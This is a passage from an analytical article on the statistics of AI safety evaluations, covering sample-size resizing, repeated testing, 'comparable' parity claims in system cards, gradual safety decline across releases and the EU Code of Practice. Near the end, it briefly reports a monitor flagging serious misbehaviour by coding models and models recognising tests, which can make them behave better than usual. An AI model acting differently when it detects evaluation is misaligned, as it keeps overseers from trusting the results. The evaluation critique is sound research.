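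Refusals can be much more distinctive. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 apologised in 0% to 4%. Given equal numbers of refusals from an early model and a late one, a reviewer who assigned those with an apology to the early model and the rest to the late one would be right at least 93% of the time. Changes between successive releases are often smaller.

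Blinding is weakest when both models answer the same prompts and the reviewer sees the two outputs side by side, so that each prompt forms a block of two. If the models' average output lengths differ by one standard deviation, a reviewer can use length to attribute a single output correctly about 69% of the time, and a pair about 76% of the time. When only one output in a pair is harmful, the other is usually a refusal. A reviewer who recognises which model wrote the refusal also knows which model produced the harmful output.

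Removing the obvious differences between models' answers does only a little to hide which model wrote them. When Sun and colleagues asked four open models to keep their answers under 100 words, a classifier's accuracy at identifying the model fell from 96.3% to 93.0%. Asking for plain text reduced it to 91.4%. When another model rephrased the answers, the classifier was still right more than 90% of the time.

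Some people could identify a model without reading any of the evaluation's outputs. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) identified which of ten models was answering with 97.7% accuracy, using only the size, direction and timing of encrypted network packets. Anyone who can question a code-named model has an easier method. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identified the exact model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases from 40 one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound". Neighbouring versions can sometimes be distinguished with one question, such as a request for the current date, which GPT-5.5 could state and GPT-5.6 could not.

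### Summaries and running totals

A reviewer who sees no individual outputs may still be able to infer the difference between the arms if given too many summaries. *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* (Kunz, Stallard and colleagues, 2016) gives the expected covariance between two outcomes when all the arms are pooled. With two arms of equal size, it is the covariance within the arms plus a quarter of the product of the differences between the arms in the two outcomes. Someone who knows the difference in one outcome can therefore use the pooled covariance to learn about the difference in the other.

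Suppose the predecessor writes 200 words on average and the new model 300, whether or not the output is harmful. A dashboard shows a pooled harm rate of 2% and an average length of 275 words for harmful outputs. Since 275 is three quarters of the way from 200 to 300, about three quarters of the harmful outputs came from the new model. The harm rates are therefore about 1% for the predecessor and 3% for the new model. Harmful outputs often differ in length from refusals, and the reader of the dashboard would have to allow for that.

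The order of the runs can be just as revealing. Evaluators often finish testing one model before starting the next. If each model gets 1,000 runs, a reviewer who sees a pooled total of 10 harmful outputs after the first 1,000 runs and 40 after all 2,000 can infer that the second model produced 30. Mixing the two models' runs in random order would prevent this.

### When the predecessor's harm rate is already known

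A developer has usually already tested the predecessor and may have published the result. Suppose the predecessor's harm rate was 1%, and a new comparison produces 20 harmful outputs in total from 500 runs of each model. The reviewer expects about 5 from the predecessor, which leaves 15 for the new model, a harm rate of 3%. The predecessor's count has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so this estimate has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points.

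Knowing the predecessor's rate does not change the error rate of a run that follows a fixed formula, because subtracting a constant from the pooled rate does not change its correlation with the observed difference. But the reviewer can now tell whether a high pooled rate suggests the new model is less safe, which matters if the reviewer can choose the sample size. If the evaluators reuse saved results from the predecessor, its count is known exactly, and the reviewer can subtract it from the pooled count to get the new model's.

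Many evaluators would run only the new model and compare it with a fixed figure instead of running the predecessor again. With a predecessor rate of 1%, a margin of 1 percentage point and a new model at the 2% boundary, this takes about 1,680 outputs, compared with about 5,060 in total for running both models.

This run uses the formula n = K × x(1−x)/m², where x is the new model's observed harm rate in stage one and K is 8.57 as before. At the boundary the new model's true rate is 2%, so 500 stage-one outputs should contain 10 harmful ones.

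| Harmful outputs in stage one | Observed rate | New sample size | Share of final data from stage one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.2% | about 1,015 | 49% |
| 10 | 2.0% | about 1,680 | 30% |
| 14 | 2.8% | about 2,330 | 21% |

The stage-one errors in the first and last rows are the same size, 0.8 points. In the final estimate, the lucky error shrinks to about 0.39 points and the unlucky one to about 0.17, so the average of the two final estimates is about 0.11 points too low. When both models run, chance errors in the predecessor's count partly offset this effect, but here that count has no chance errors.

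The predecessor's rate is now a constant, so the observed harm rate and the observed difference rise and fall together exactly, and ρ is 1. The approximation used for two models becomes excess ≈ ½ × φ(z)/√H, where H is the expected number of harmful outputs in the final run. At the boundary the new model's rate is r times the predecessor's, and the margin is r − 1 times the predecessor's rate. For rare harms, H is therefore K × (r/(r−1))², and

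excess ≈ φ(z)/(2√K) × (r−1)/r, or about 1.8 × (r−1)/r percentage points.

| Boundary rate ÷ predecessor's rate (r) | Harmful outputs in the final run | False parity rate, new model only | False parity rate, both models run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 34 | 5.9% | 5.2% |
| 3 | about 19 | 6.2% | 5.4% |
| 5 | about 13 | 6.4% | 5.8% |

The contrast is greater for tighter margins. With boundary rates of 5% and 7%, the excess is about 0.5 points if only the new model runs and about 0.04 points if both do. These figures again assume a test that is exact when the sample size is fixed. The usual normal-approximation test already has an error rate of about 6.9% when r is 2, and resizing raises that to about 7.8%.

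Treating the old rate as exact can cause more false claims of parity than resizing does. If the predecessor's 1% rate came from 1,000 runs, its standard error is about 0.31 percentage points, nearly as large as the new model's 0.34. An analysis that ignores this error has a false parity rate of about 11%, even without resizing.

### Testing until the model passes

An evaluator who can see the difference may do something simpler than change the sample size by a formula: test for parity, add more runs if the test fails, and stop as soon as it succeeds. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the effect of this in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* quotes their error rates for a nominal 5% test as 14.2% after 5 equally spaced tests, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping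 rules*, gives a fuller table:

| Number of tests | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

These are two-sided tests for any difference between two treatments. A one-sided parity test at the boundary behaves similarly. We calculate that two equally spaced tests, each at the 5% level, give an overall false-positive rate of about 8%.

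The rates are lower for yes-or-no outcomes when the early tests have too little data to reject anything. *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (Statistics in Seattle, 2014) simulated an analyst testing a coin for fairness after every toss. The analyst wrongly concluded that a fair coin was unfair in about 23% of simulations within 100 tosses and 26% within 150.

Repeated testing inflates the error rate far more than blinded resizing does, because the evaluator stops as soon as the test gives a false claim. Each further test can add false claims but can never remove one. A resized run is tested only once, at the end, and a lucky start only gives the early data somewhat more weight. Even the worst-case reviewer described above, with full knowledge of the arms, cannot raise the error rate of a 5% test above 11.5% by changing the sample size once. With repeated testing, the error rate approaches 100% as the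 number of tests grows.

Larger samples reduce the excess error from resizing, but not from repeated testing. Five tests give an error rate of about 14% whether each adds a thousand runs or a million. Evaluators who want to test repeatedly need a stricter threshold for each test, which sequential methods provide.

Repeated testing was common in medicine before such methods became standard. Pocock reports a survey of cancer trials in which 33 of 40 investigators had analysed their results during the trial. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping, 22 had no rule and 6 relied on repeated significance tests. Repeated testing can happen more easily in AI evaluation, since another thousand runs may take minutes instead of months.

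### Hiding the tallies in software

Drug trials address this by restricting access to interim results. According to Ciolino and colleagues, these results should stay with an independent monitoring board and one unblinded statistician, and the investigators should hear only the recommendations. In an AI evaluation, a program could do this job. It would send prompts to the two models in random order, remove the models' names before grading, and store each grade with a code that only the program can match to a model. At the review, it would count the harmful outputs from both models together, apply a formula the evaluators fixed beforehand, and start the extra runs. It would release each model's tally only after the final test.

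The program does not have to show anyone the pooled count or even the new sample size. Investigators in a clinical trial must know how many patients to recruit, but evaluators can prepare a large enough set of prompts in advance. With the new size hidden, nobody could use it to work out the pooled rate and then, if the predecessor's rate is public, the new model's rate. The evaluators would also have to hide the progress bar, the bill and the response times until the end, since each could reveal the size or identify a model.

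Such a program would prevent repeated testing and discretionary changes to the sample size within the run it controls. It would not remove the small excess in a genuinely blinded run, which comes from the formula itself. It would not help when the run includes only the new model, because the "pooled" count is then the new model's count and ρ is 1 no matter who sees it. Hiding the models' names also would not stop a grader from treating their styles differently.

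The program also cannot control runs outside it. A developer could test the new model privately and submit it only after a good result, or repeat the evaluation with fresh prompts until it passes. Three independent attempts at a 5% test give a 14% chance of at least one false parity claim, even if every attempt is perfectly blinded. To prevent that, someone outside the team would need a record of every attempt, including the failures.

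## Release documents that call a new model comparable

When AI developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes how they tested it. Many system cards contain parity claims, often in words such as "comparable" or "on par". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) is the clearest example because it defines "comparable" as "not statistically significantly different" under an exact paired McNemar test. The card compares the new model with its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant (there was no GPT-5.4 Instant). Readers can use the published scores to estimate how large a difference OpenAI could have missed.

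### How the McNemar test works

OpenAI tested both models on the same sets of difficult conversations, which were based on real ChatGPT use. Each model's score is the share of conversations in which its output did not break OpenAI's policies.

The McNemar test uses only the conversations where the two models' grades differ. If the models are equally safe, each of these conversations is equally likely to count against either model, like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that the same number of fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly, in either direction.

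Suppose all k disagreements count against the new model. The probability that k fair coin tosses all land on one particular side is (1/2)ᵏ, and doubling it to allow for either side gives p = 2 × (1/2)ᵏ.

| Disagreements, all against the new model | p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.031 |

Six is the smallest number of disagreements that can be significant at the 5% level, however many conversations the evaluators used. If one disagreement counts against the predecessor, at least eight must count against the new model.

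### The fall in the extremism score

GPT-5.3 Instant scored a perfect 1.000 on conversations about extremism, and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.943. OpenAI did not mark the drop as significant, so the two models count as comparable in this category.

OpenAI does not give the number of conversations in the set, but if each received a single yes-or-no grade, we can infer from the scores that there were 53. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored 0.981. The smallest set that can produce both that score and GPT-5.5 Instant's 0.943 has 53 conversations, with one failure for GPT-5.2 Instant and three for GPT-5.5 Instant. Some larger sets, such as one with 106 conversations, could also produce these scores. But in any of those, GPT-5.5 Instant would have had at least six failures against none for its predecessor, and OpenAI would have marked the fall as significant.

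GPT-5.5 Instant then failed in three conversations that its predecessor handled safely, which gives a p-value of 0.25. The fall in safety could easily be due to chance, but the true fall could also be much larger. When 3 of 53 conversations fail, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 14%. The increase can't exceed the new model's failure rate, so the data rule out only increases above about 14 percentage points. A non-inferiority test that relied on this bound would not have supported a parity claim with a margin of 2, 5 or 10 points.

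Even with no failures in 53 conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be 5.5%. The formula for shared prompts requires about 1,070 conversations, roughly twenty times as many, for a margin of 2 percentage points and a disagreement rate of 5%.

The figures below show how often a worse model would count as comparable under OpenAI's rule, assuming 53 conversations and a predecessor that never fails.

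| True failure rate of the new model | Chance that the result is "comparable" |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 15% | 17% |
| 20% | 3% |

For a margin of 10 points, the false parity rate is therefore 56%. By comparison, blinded resizing usually raises the false parity rate by less than one percentage point.

Later results suggest that the decline may have been mostly noise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for its August release, gives the same two models extremism scores of 0.943 and 0.925, which fit three and four failures out of 53. OpenAI warns that it changes its policies, graders and datasets over time, so scores from different cards are not directly comparable. The new scores make a large decline less likely, but OpenAI did not have them in May, when its evidence could not distinguish a small decline from a large one.

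### Other falls that did not count as significant

Readers can apply a rough check to any score without knowing the size of the test set. If a fall of d points is not significant in a two-sided 5% test, its standard error must be at least about d/1.96. The upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is then at least d + 1.645 × d/1.96, or about 1.84d, so a parity claim would need a margin wider than that. The figures below show the results of this check for three falls that OpenAI reported as not significant in May.

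| Category | Failure rate, GPT-5.3 Instant | Failure rate, GPT-5.5 Instant | Increase | Margin needed for a parity claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 9.6% | 17.3% | 7.7 points | more than about 14 points |
| Sexual content involving minors | 15.5% | 19.0% | 3.5 points | more than about 6 points |
| Emotional reliance | 0.5% | 3.7% | 3.2 points | more than about 6 points |

On emotional reliance, which OpenAI tests in long simulated conversations, the new model's failure rate was about seven times its predecessor's.

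OpenAI marked a 5.1-point fall in the sexual content score as significant, but not a 7.7-point fall in the hate score. The most likely reason is that the test sets differ in size. The size of fall that still counts as "comparable" therefore differs between rows of the table, and readers cannot work it out without the number of conversations in each set.

The rule also works badly for very large tests. If the models disagreed on 2% of 100,000 conversations, an increase of only 0.09 percentage points would be statistically significant. A developer following OpenAI's rule would have to report that the new model was not comparable, although few people would care about such a small difference.

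OpenAI built the sets around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and it tests the model without ChatGPT's additional safeguards, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use. A 5-point increase in these tests could correspond to a tiny increase in real conversations. That makes it harder to choose a margin, because the developer has to work out how much a point on the difficult set matters to users.

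OpenAI used a different criterion for a test of gender bias, which compares how often a model gives stereotyped answers to users with male and female names. The score, where higher is worse, rose 40%, from 0.0072 for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.0101 for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI found no meaningful difference because the confidence intervals overlapped. But two intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. If the scores are independent and have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the p-value is below about 0.006. The overlap criterion therefore makes it even easier to call two models comparable than the usual 5% rule does.

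### Testing many categories at once

The May card has eight categories of harmful content. If two models were truly equal in all eight, separate tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm up to a third of the time. Statisticians often correct for this by making each test stricter. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests.

That correction favors the developer here, because fewer falls count as significant. With eight categories, the threshold for each would be 0.625%, and a fall would need nine one-way disagreements instead of six to be significant. OpenAI does not mention such a correction. Under its definition, a correction would have weakened the parity claims while making the statistics look more careful.

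A developer that claims parity only when the new model passes a non-inferiority test in every category does not need to correct for multiple testing. A model that is worse by the margin in even one category has at most a 5% chance of passing that category's test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. However, requiring a pass in every category lowers power. If each of eight independent tests has 90% power, a model that is as safe as its predecessor in every category passes all eight only 43% of the time. Raising this to 90% takes about 75% more prompts in each category.

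Testing each category separately can also miss a pattern across categories. In the May card, OpenAI reports the share of safe outputs for 15 tests covering difficult conversations, images and long simulated conversations. GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower than its predecessor in 13 of the 15. If the models were truly equal in every test and the tests shared no prompts, at least 13 of the 15 scores would move in the same direction only about 0.7% of the time. OpenAI described the models as comparable, or the fall as not significant, in 13 of the 15 tests, and scores fell in 11 of those 13.

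The August card has the same tally. GPT-5.6 Sol, a new default model for ChatGPT, scored lower than the version it replaced in 13 of 15 tests of the same kind. But it did better in five of six new tests of how models treat users under 18. OpenAI also chose a demanding baseline, a June update that was much safer than the original GPT-5.5 Instant. Against the original, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher in six of the eight categories of difficult conversations.

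We chose to count the falls after seeing the scores, and a count ignores how large each fall was. A developer could do this more rigorously by choosing weights for the categories in advance and running one non-inferiority test on the weighted average. That test would detect a small decline across many categories, but the developer would still need separate tests to detect a large decline in just one.

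### Decline over several releases

OpenAI compares each new model with the one immediately before it. A series of small declines can then add up without any single comparison being significant. In the May card, the scores for sexual content involving minors were:

| Model | Score | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.924 | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.908 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.845 | 15.5% |
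| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.810 | 19.0% |

The failure rate rose to two and a half times its original level over three releases. OpenAI called GPT-5.5 Instant comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant in this category and did not report a test against GPT-5.1 Instant.

An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose each release is truly 4 points worse than the last, and the standard error of any comparison is 3 points. A two-sided 5% test against the previous release would miss each 4-point decline about 73% of the time. After three releases, a direct comparison with the first model would detect the total decline of 12 points about 98% of the time.

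Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. If a slightly inferior drug passes a non-inferiority trial and then becomes the comparator in the next trial, a series of successful trials can end with a drug that is much worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied the same danger for medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (2021). They considered a developer who repeatedly proposes updates to an algorithm under a fixed approval policy. In their simulations, performance regularly deteriorated under simple policies that did not control the error rate over the whole series. Policies that limited the number or share of bad approvals controlled the deterioration and still approved most of the useful updates.

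A non-inferiority test with a sensible margin can still let safety decline over several releases if each model is compared only with the one before it. With a margin of 2 percentage points, five releases that are each just inside the margin could raise a harm rate from 5% to almost 15%. Evaluators can prevent this by also testing each new model against a fixed earlier model, with one margin for the total change.

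The danger grows with the number of releases. OpenAI changed its main ChatGPT model four times between early May and early August 2026. In the autumn, it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card for an October update, and then the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) six weeks later.

The failure rate on sexual content involving minors fell and then rose. In the August card, which re-scores the earlier models, it is 17.1% for the original GPT-5.5 Instant (a score of 0.829) and 0.9% for the version from later in May (0.991). It then rose to 6.1% with the June update and 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol only with the June update, not with the late-May version, and reported no significant difference in this category.

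Readers can follow these trends because OpenAI retests several older models and reports their scores in one table. Comparing scores from separate cards would not work. For example, GPT-5.3 Instant's score for hate was 0.904 in the May card and 1.000 in the August card, though OpenAI lists it as the same model in both.

Gradual change can also hide a growing capability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards, makes this criticism of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In one biology exercise, graders estimated that teams using the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without it, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic did not make clear what number would have triggered its next safety threshold. He agrees with the decision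 not to trigger it but doubts that the method would detect when a model becomes dangerous.

### Other parity claims in 2026

OpenAI made a similar claim two weeks before the GPT-5.5 Instant release. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the main GPT-5.5 model as "on par" with GPT-5.4 Thinking and most regressions as not statistically significant. The extremism score fell from 1.000 to 0.925. If the set again had 53 conversations, there were four new failures, which gives a p-value of 0.125.

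The score for hate fell from 0.943 to 0.868. OpenAI investigated and found that the new model had translated hateful text at users' request, which OpenAI's policies allow. This explanation may well be right, and OpenAI left the original score in the table. But developers who re-examine only disappointing results will find grading errors that lowered the new model's score and miss those that raised it. A fairer check would re-grade all the disagreements between the two models in the category, without showing graders which model produced which output.

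In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was "broadly comparable" to earlier versions in the tests for users under 18, with no statistically significant differences. Yet it scored 0.808 on eating disorders, compared with 0.635 for the June update, and its score on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities was 0.14 higher.

If an ordinary 5% test could not detect a 17-point gain, the standard error was at least about 9 points. The same test would have been just as likely to miss a 17-point decline, and a parity claim with 90% power would have required a margin of about 26 points. The statement may also be wrong. Two models in the same row have scores of 0.637 and 0.635, and a difference that small would normally require more than 300 graded answers. With that many independent answers, a 17-point gain would be highly significant.

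OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) introduces its content tests by stating that Astra performed "on par with or better than" GPT-5.6 Sol across all safety evaluations. OpenAI describes a decline on hate in the image tests as not statistically significant. In the cybersecurity tests, Astra's failure rate on realistic chats was 3.0%, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the number of chats, readers cannot tell whether the difference is noise.

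In the same card, OpenAI tested the models on a fixed set of jailbreaks and reported 95% confidence intervals, which are more informative than a statement about significance. But the attacks came from AI systems that OpenAI had instructed to break its earlier models. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of all attacks, and half of the attacks that break one also break the other. In a test using only attacks that broke the older model, the older model would fail every time and the newer one half the time, although the two are equally safe. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' low scores are expected for this reason. Tests like this can show that a developer has fixed known weaknesses, but they are unsuitable for showing that a new model is as safe as its predecessor.

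In its summary of the tests for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic likewise reports that the model "performs comparably" to Claude Opus 4.8 in areas including child safety and user wellbeing. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes overall performance as comparable to that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, with better timing in how the model engages with potentially harmful requests. Anthropic gives no margin for "comparable" in either summary.

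Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5's resistance to malicious attacks as broadly comparable to that of two earlier models, and its scores in coding and computer-use tests lay between theirs. If only one of those earlier models is acceptable, a score between theirs does not show whether the new model is acceptable. Anthropic also disclosed weaknesses in child safety, which it largely addressed by changing the instructions that Claude receives in the claude.ai app. That change would not protect users of other products whose developers write their own instructions.

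A developer can also report a less favourable overall judgement. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Evidence from real traffic

Developers have stronger evidence for some of their claims than the small content tests provide. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.5 write a new final response for each, and graded the responses automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's responses might break OpenAI's harassment policy.

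This method is useful for a parity claim because the conversations resemble ordinary use and a large developer has an almost unlimited supply of them. The developer needs a large supply because ruling out a 50% increase in a harm rate of 0.056%, with 90% power, requires about 122,000 responses per model under the formula for independent samples.

OpenAI checked the method by also applying it to the old model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. The model's rewritten responses should have had about the same harm rate as its real ones, but OpenAI found differences and warns that the method's estimates are sometimes significantly biased. A larger sample would not remove that bias. OpenAI also suspected that, in a related test of deception, removing personal details had produced different numbers of false alarms for the two models.

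The best evidence comes from OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Sol on 50,319 coding tasks from its own staff. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 42 times for the new model and 66 times for the old one. We can test these counts for non-inferiority. The new model had 24 fewer flags, and the standard error of this difference is at most about √(42 + 66), or 10.4. The upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for the new model's count minus the old model's is −24 + 1.645 × 10.4, or about −7 flags. Even this upper end favours the new model, so the result would support a parity claim with any margin, provided that the monitor treated both models alike.

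OpenAI checked whether GPT-6 Sol had fewer serious flags because it recognised tests more often, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. GPT-6 Sol's written reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 4.76% of tasks, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which any of three models showed such awareness, GPT-6 Sol still had about 37% fewer serious flags. OpenAI also reported that one kind of less serious behaviour, moving data where it should not go, had become more common.

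Developers also check new models in online experiments, during limited use by real people. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate in simulated conversations about self-harm was 9.9%, three times the 3.3% of the June update. OpenAI called the difference statistically significant, but said it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments and promised to investigate the discrepancy. Reporting a bad result like this is more useful to readers than a general statement of parity. But OpenAI does not say how large an increase the online experiments could have detected, so their finding of no increase has the same weakness as an unflagged fall in the content tests.

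For its content tests, OpenAI gives no margin, power calculation or explanation of how it chose the number of conversations. It does report using more than 600 prompts for the gender-bias test and 350 questions for a virology test, so it can provide such details. It also does not describe adding conversations midway based on pooled results, so nothing suggests that blinded resizing affected these claims. A reader could run the non-inferiority test without seeing the conversations, given a prespecified margin and the counts of disagreements in each direction.

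### The EU's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

A finding that a new model is as safe as an earlier one can also reduce a developer's obligations. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models and their most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Under the Code, a developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one for a particular risk.

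The developer first needs a safe reference model. This must be a model that was on the market before the Code's publication or one that has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also know enough about how it works and behaves. The new model then has to meet several conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
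- The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks are all no higher than those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. A higher score is worse here because the benchmarks measure dangerous capabilities.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has increased.

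Some tolerance on the benchmark scores is unavoidable. If two models are equally safe, chance alone puts the new model's score above the old one's about half the time. With no tolerance, an equally safe model would pass all of ten independent benchmarks only about once in a thousand attempts.

But the Code gives no number for the tolerance, and developers could read "a negligible margin of error" as either a difference too small to matter, as with a non-inferiority margin, or a difference small enough to be measurement error, which is closer to OpenAI's definition of "comparable". Under the second reading, a more dangerous model could qualify more easily on a smaller benchmark, because smaller benchmarks have larger measurement error.

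The Code also requires developers to allow for uncertainty, including measurement error, with a sufficiently wide safety margin. This supports the first reading, because more uncertainty should make the claim harder to establish. A developer could satisfy both requirements by fixing a small margin for each benchmark in advance and running a non-inferiority test against it.

The choice between these readings matters because a false finding of parity could remove the independent tests most likely to expose it. Developers who sign the Code must normally have qualified outside evaluators test a model for each serious risk. They do not have to do this for a risk on which the model counts as similarly safe or safer, nor do they have to give outside evaluators free access to the model for that risk after its release.

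The requirements for the reference model limit bio-creep to some extent, since a developer cannot use a model as the reference if it has never fully assessed that model's risks. But the Code does not tie a developer to one reference model permanently. If each new model completes the assessment and becomes the reference for the next, small increases in risk within the tolerance can still accumulate.

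## Resizing a run while holding the false parity rate

### Two equivalence studies with a stated margin

Developers rarely state a margin in their release documents, but researchers have used one to test language models for equivalence. Gringras registered a margin of ±2 percentage points before collecting data for a study of scaffolds. Six models answered up to 2,617 questions from four safety benchmarks, directly and through each of three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored responses. With all models and benchmarks combined, two of the scaffolds each lowered the share of safe responses by 0.8 points (90% intervals −1.19 to −0.30 and −1.37 to −0.28). Both intervals lie inside the margin, so Gringras declared these scaffolds equivalent to direct use. Both decreases were also statistically significant, so they would not have counted as "comparable" under OpenAI's definition. The third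 scaffold, which splits a question into parts and often loses the answer options in the process, lowered the share by 7.3 points.

Only 4 of the 12 comparisons between a scaffold and direct use on a single benchmark passed the equivalence test. Some of the others failed because the scaffold helped. A scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer raised the score by 4.1 points on a test of truthfulness and by 2.1 points on a test of flattery. Both would have passed a non-inferiority test. The combined result for this scaffold also averages over large differences between models. GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 each lost 3.9 points, while Llama 4 gained 3.8.

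Gringras chose the number of questions in advance, using a power calculation for detecting a fall of about 5.8 points among 500 cases. That calculation does not suit an equivalence test. With 500 independent answers per condition and 90% of them safe, the 90% interval for the difference extends about 3.1 points either side of the estimate, so it cannot fit inside a margin of ±2 points. The combined comparisons passed because they used many more answers and the same questions in each condition. Gringras later added a sixth model and replaced a set of questions that turned out not to measure safety, but did not use pooled results to resize the study.

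Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, asks how many test items an equivalence claim needs. Developers compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely, and often say that this barely reduces accuracy. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons of an original and a compressed model on the same items. The number needed depends on how often the two models disagree, as it does for harm rates with shared prompts. At the median disagreement rate of 12%, a margin of ±2 points requires 1,855 items. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, requires 2,164. GPQA, a harder science test, requires only 749 because the models disagree less often on it.

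These figures are too low for the 80% power that Singh intends. The formula is for a test in one direction, but an equivalence test must succeed in both. If the two models are equally accurate, an equivalence test on 1,855 items succeeds about 60% of the time, and reaching 80% power takes about 2,570 items. The original figures are correct for a non-inferiority test.

Most published comparisons did not meet even the lower requirement. Only 121 of the 1,707 passed an equivalence test at ±2 points, and about 71% showed neither equivalence nor a significant difference. Singh also ran new comparisons of two compression methods. In one, the methods scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems but disagreed on 17.7% of them. At that rate of disagreement, the comparison would have needed 2,730 problems. Singh did not resize any comparison midway. A separate audit examined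 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none had stated a margin in advance.

Singh's data measure accuracy, not harm, but they show why evaluators might want to resize a run. The middle half of the disagreement rates ranges from 6.4% to 22.5%, and the required number of items ranges from 994 to 3,478. A planner who guessed that number from past comparisons could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

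### Limits on the final size

The simplest protection is to limit how much the review can change the sample size. Glimm and colleagues recommend at least 15 patients per arm in stage one and a final size at least twice and at most three times that of stage one. They would relax the twofold minimum if stage one has more than 30 patients per arm. In their simulations, the error rate was at most 5.3% with all three limits, compared with up to 6.3% without limits.

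The minimum sample size matters more than the maximum at the margins most trials use. It keeps stage one from supplying more than half of the final data, so the investigators cannot stop and test on lucky early results alone.

The two ratios carry over to harm rates, but the figure of 15 patients does not, because 15 runs would usually contain no harmful output. The ratios also protect against a reviewer who has worked out which model is ahead. With complete freedom over the final size, the worst-case reviewer described earlier could raise the error rate of a 5% test to 11.5%. We calculate that requiring the final size to be between two and three times stage one limits this rate to about 5.7%. Testing at a nominal 4.3% would lower the worst-case rate to 5%, but would take about 5% more runs for the same power. This calculation assumes that the test statistic is close to normal.

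The drawback is that the review can correct only moderate planning errors. With 1,000 runs per model in stage one and a margin of 2 percentage points, about 840 runs per model would be enough if the true harm rate is 2%, but the evaluators must do 2,000. If the rate is 10%, they need 3,855 but must stop at 3,000, which lowers the power from 90% to about 83%.

The limits would still be needed with a better estimate of the variance. Grayling, Mander and Wason (2018) studied trials in which each patient receives several treatments in turn, the medical counterpart of shared prompts, in *Blinded and unblinded sample size reestimation in crossover trials balanced for period*. One of their blinded estimates uses the randomisation blocks and is correct on average even if the treatments differ. In many of their simulations, the blinded methods did about as well as an unblinded one. But these simulations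 were of superiority tests. In a non-inferiority test, an estimate that is correct on average can still rise and fall with the observed difference, which causes the excess false parity claims.

### A stricter nominal level

Investigators can also let the sample size vary and make the final test stricter. Friede and Kieser illustrate this with a severe depression trial that measured the change in patients' scores on a standard symptom scale. The non-inferiority margin was 2.5 points, the review came after 100 patients, and the trial could not exceed 500. They simulated the trial a million times at each of many standard deviations of the scores, up to 15 points. When the final test used a nominal level of 2.36%, the actual error rate stayed at or below the intended 2.5%.

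Correcting the level from 2.5% to 2.36% increases the required sample size by only about 1.5% at 90% power. For harm rates, the correction would usually be similar in size. In the earlier example of a predecessor with a 1% harm rate and a margin of 2 points, blinded resizing adds about 0.4 percentage points to the false parity rate, so a nominal level of about 4.6% would offset the increase.

This protection covers only the resizing rule that the investigators simulated, over the range of standard deviations or harm rates they tried. If they depart from the rule because the new size looks expensive, or if the true value lies outside the range, they no longer know the error rate. The limits described above are more robust, because the 5.7% bound holds for any resizing rule that stays within them.

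### Testing each stage separately

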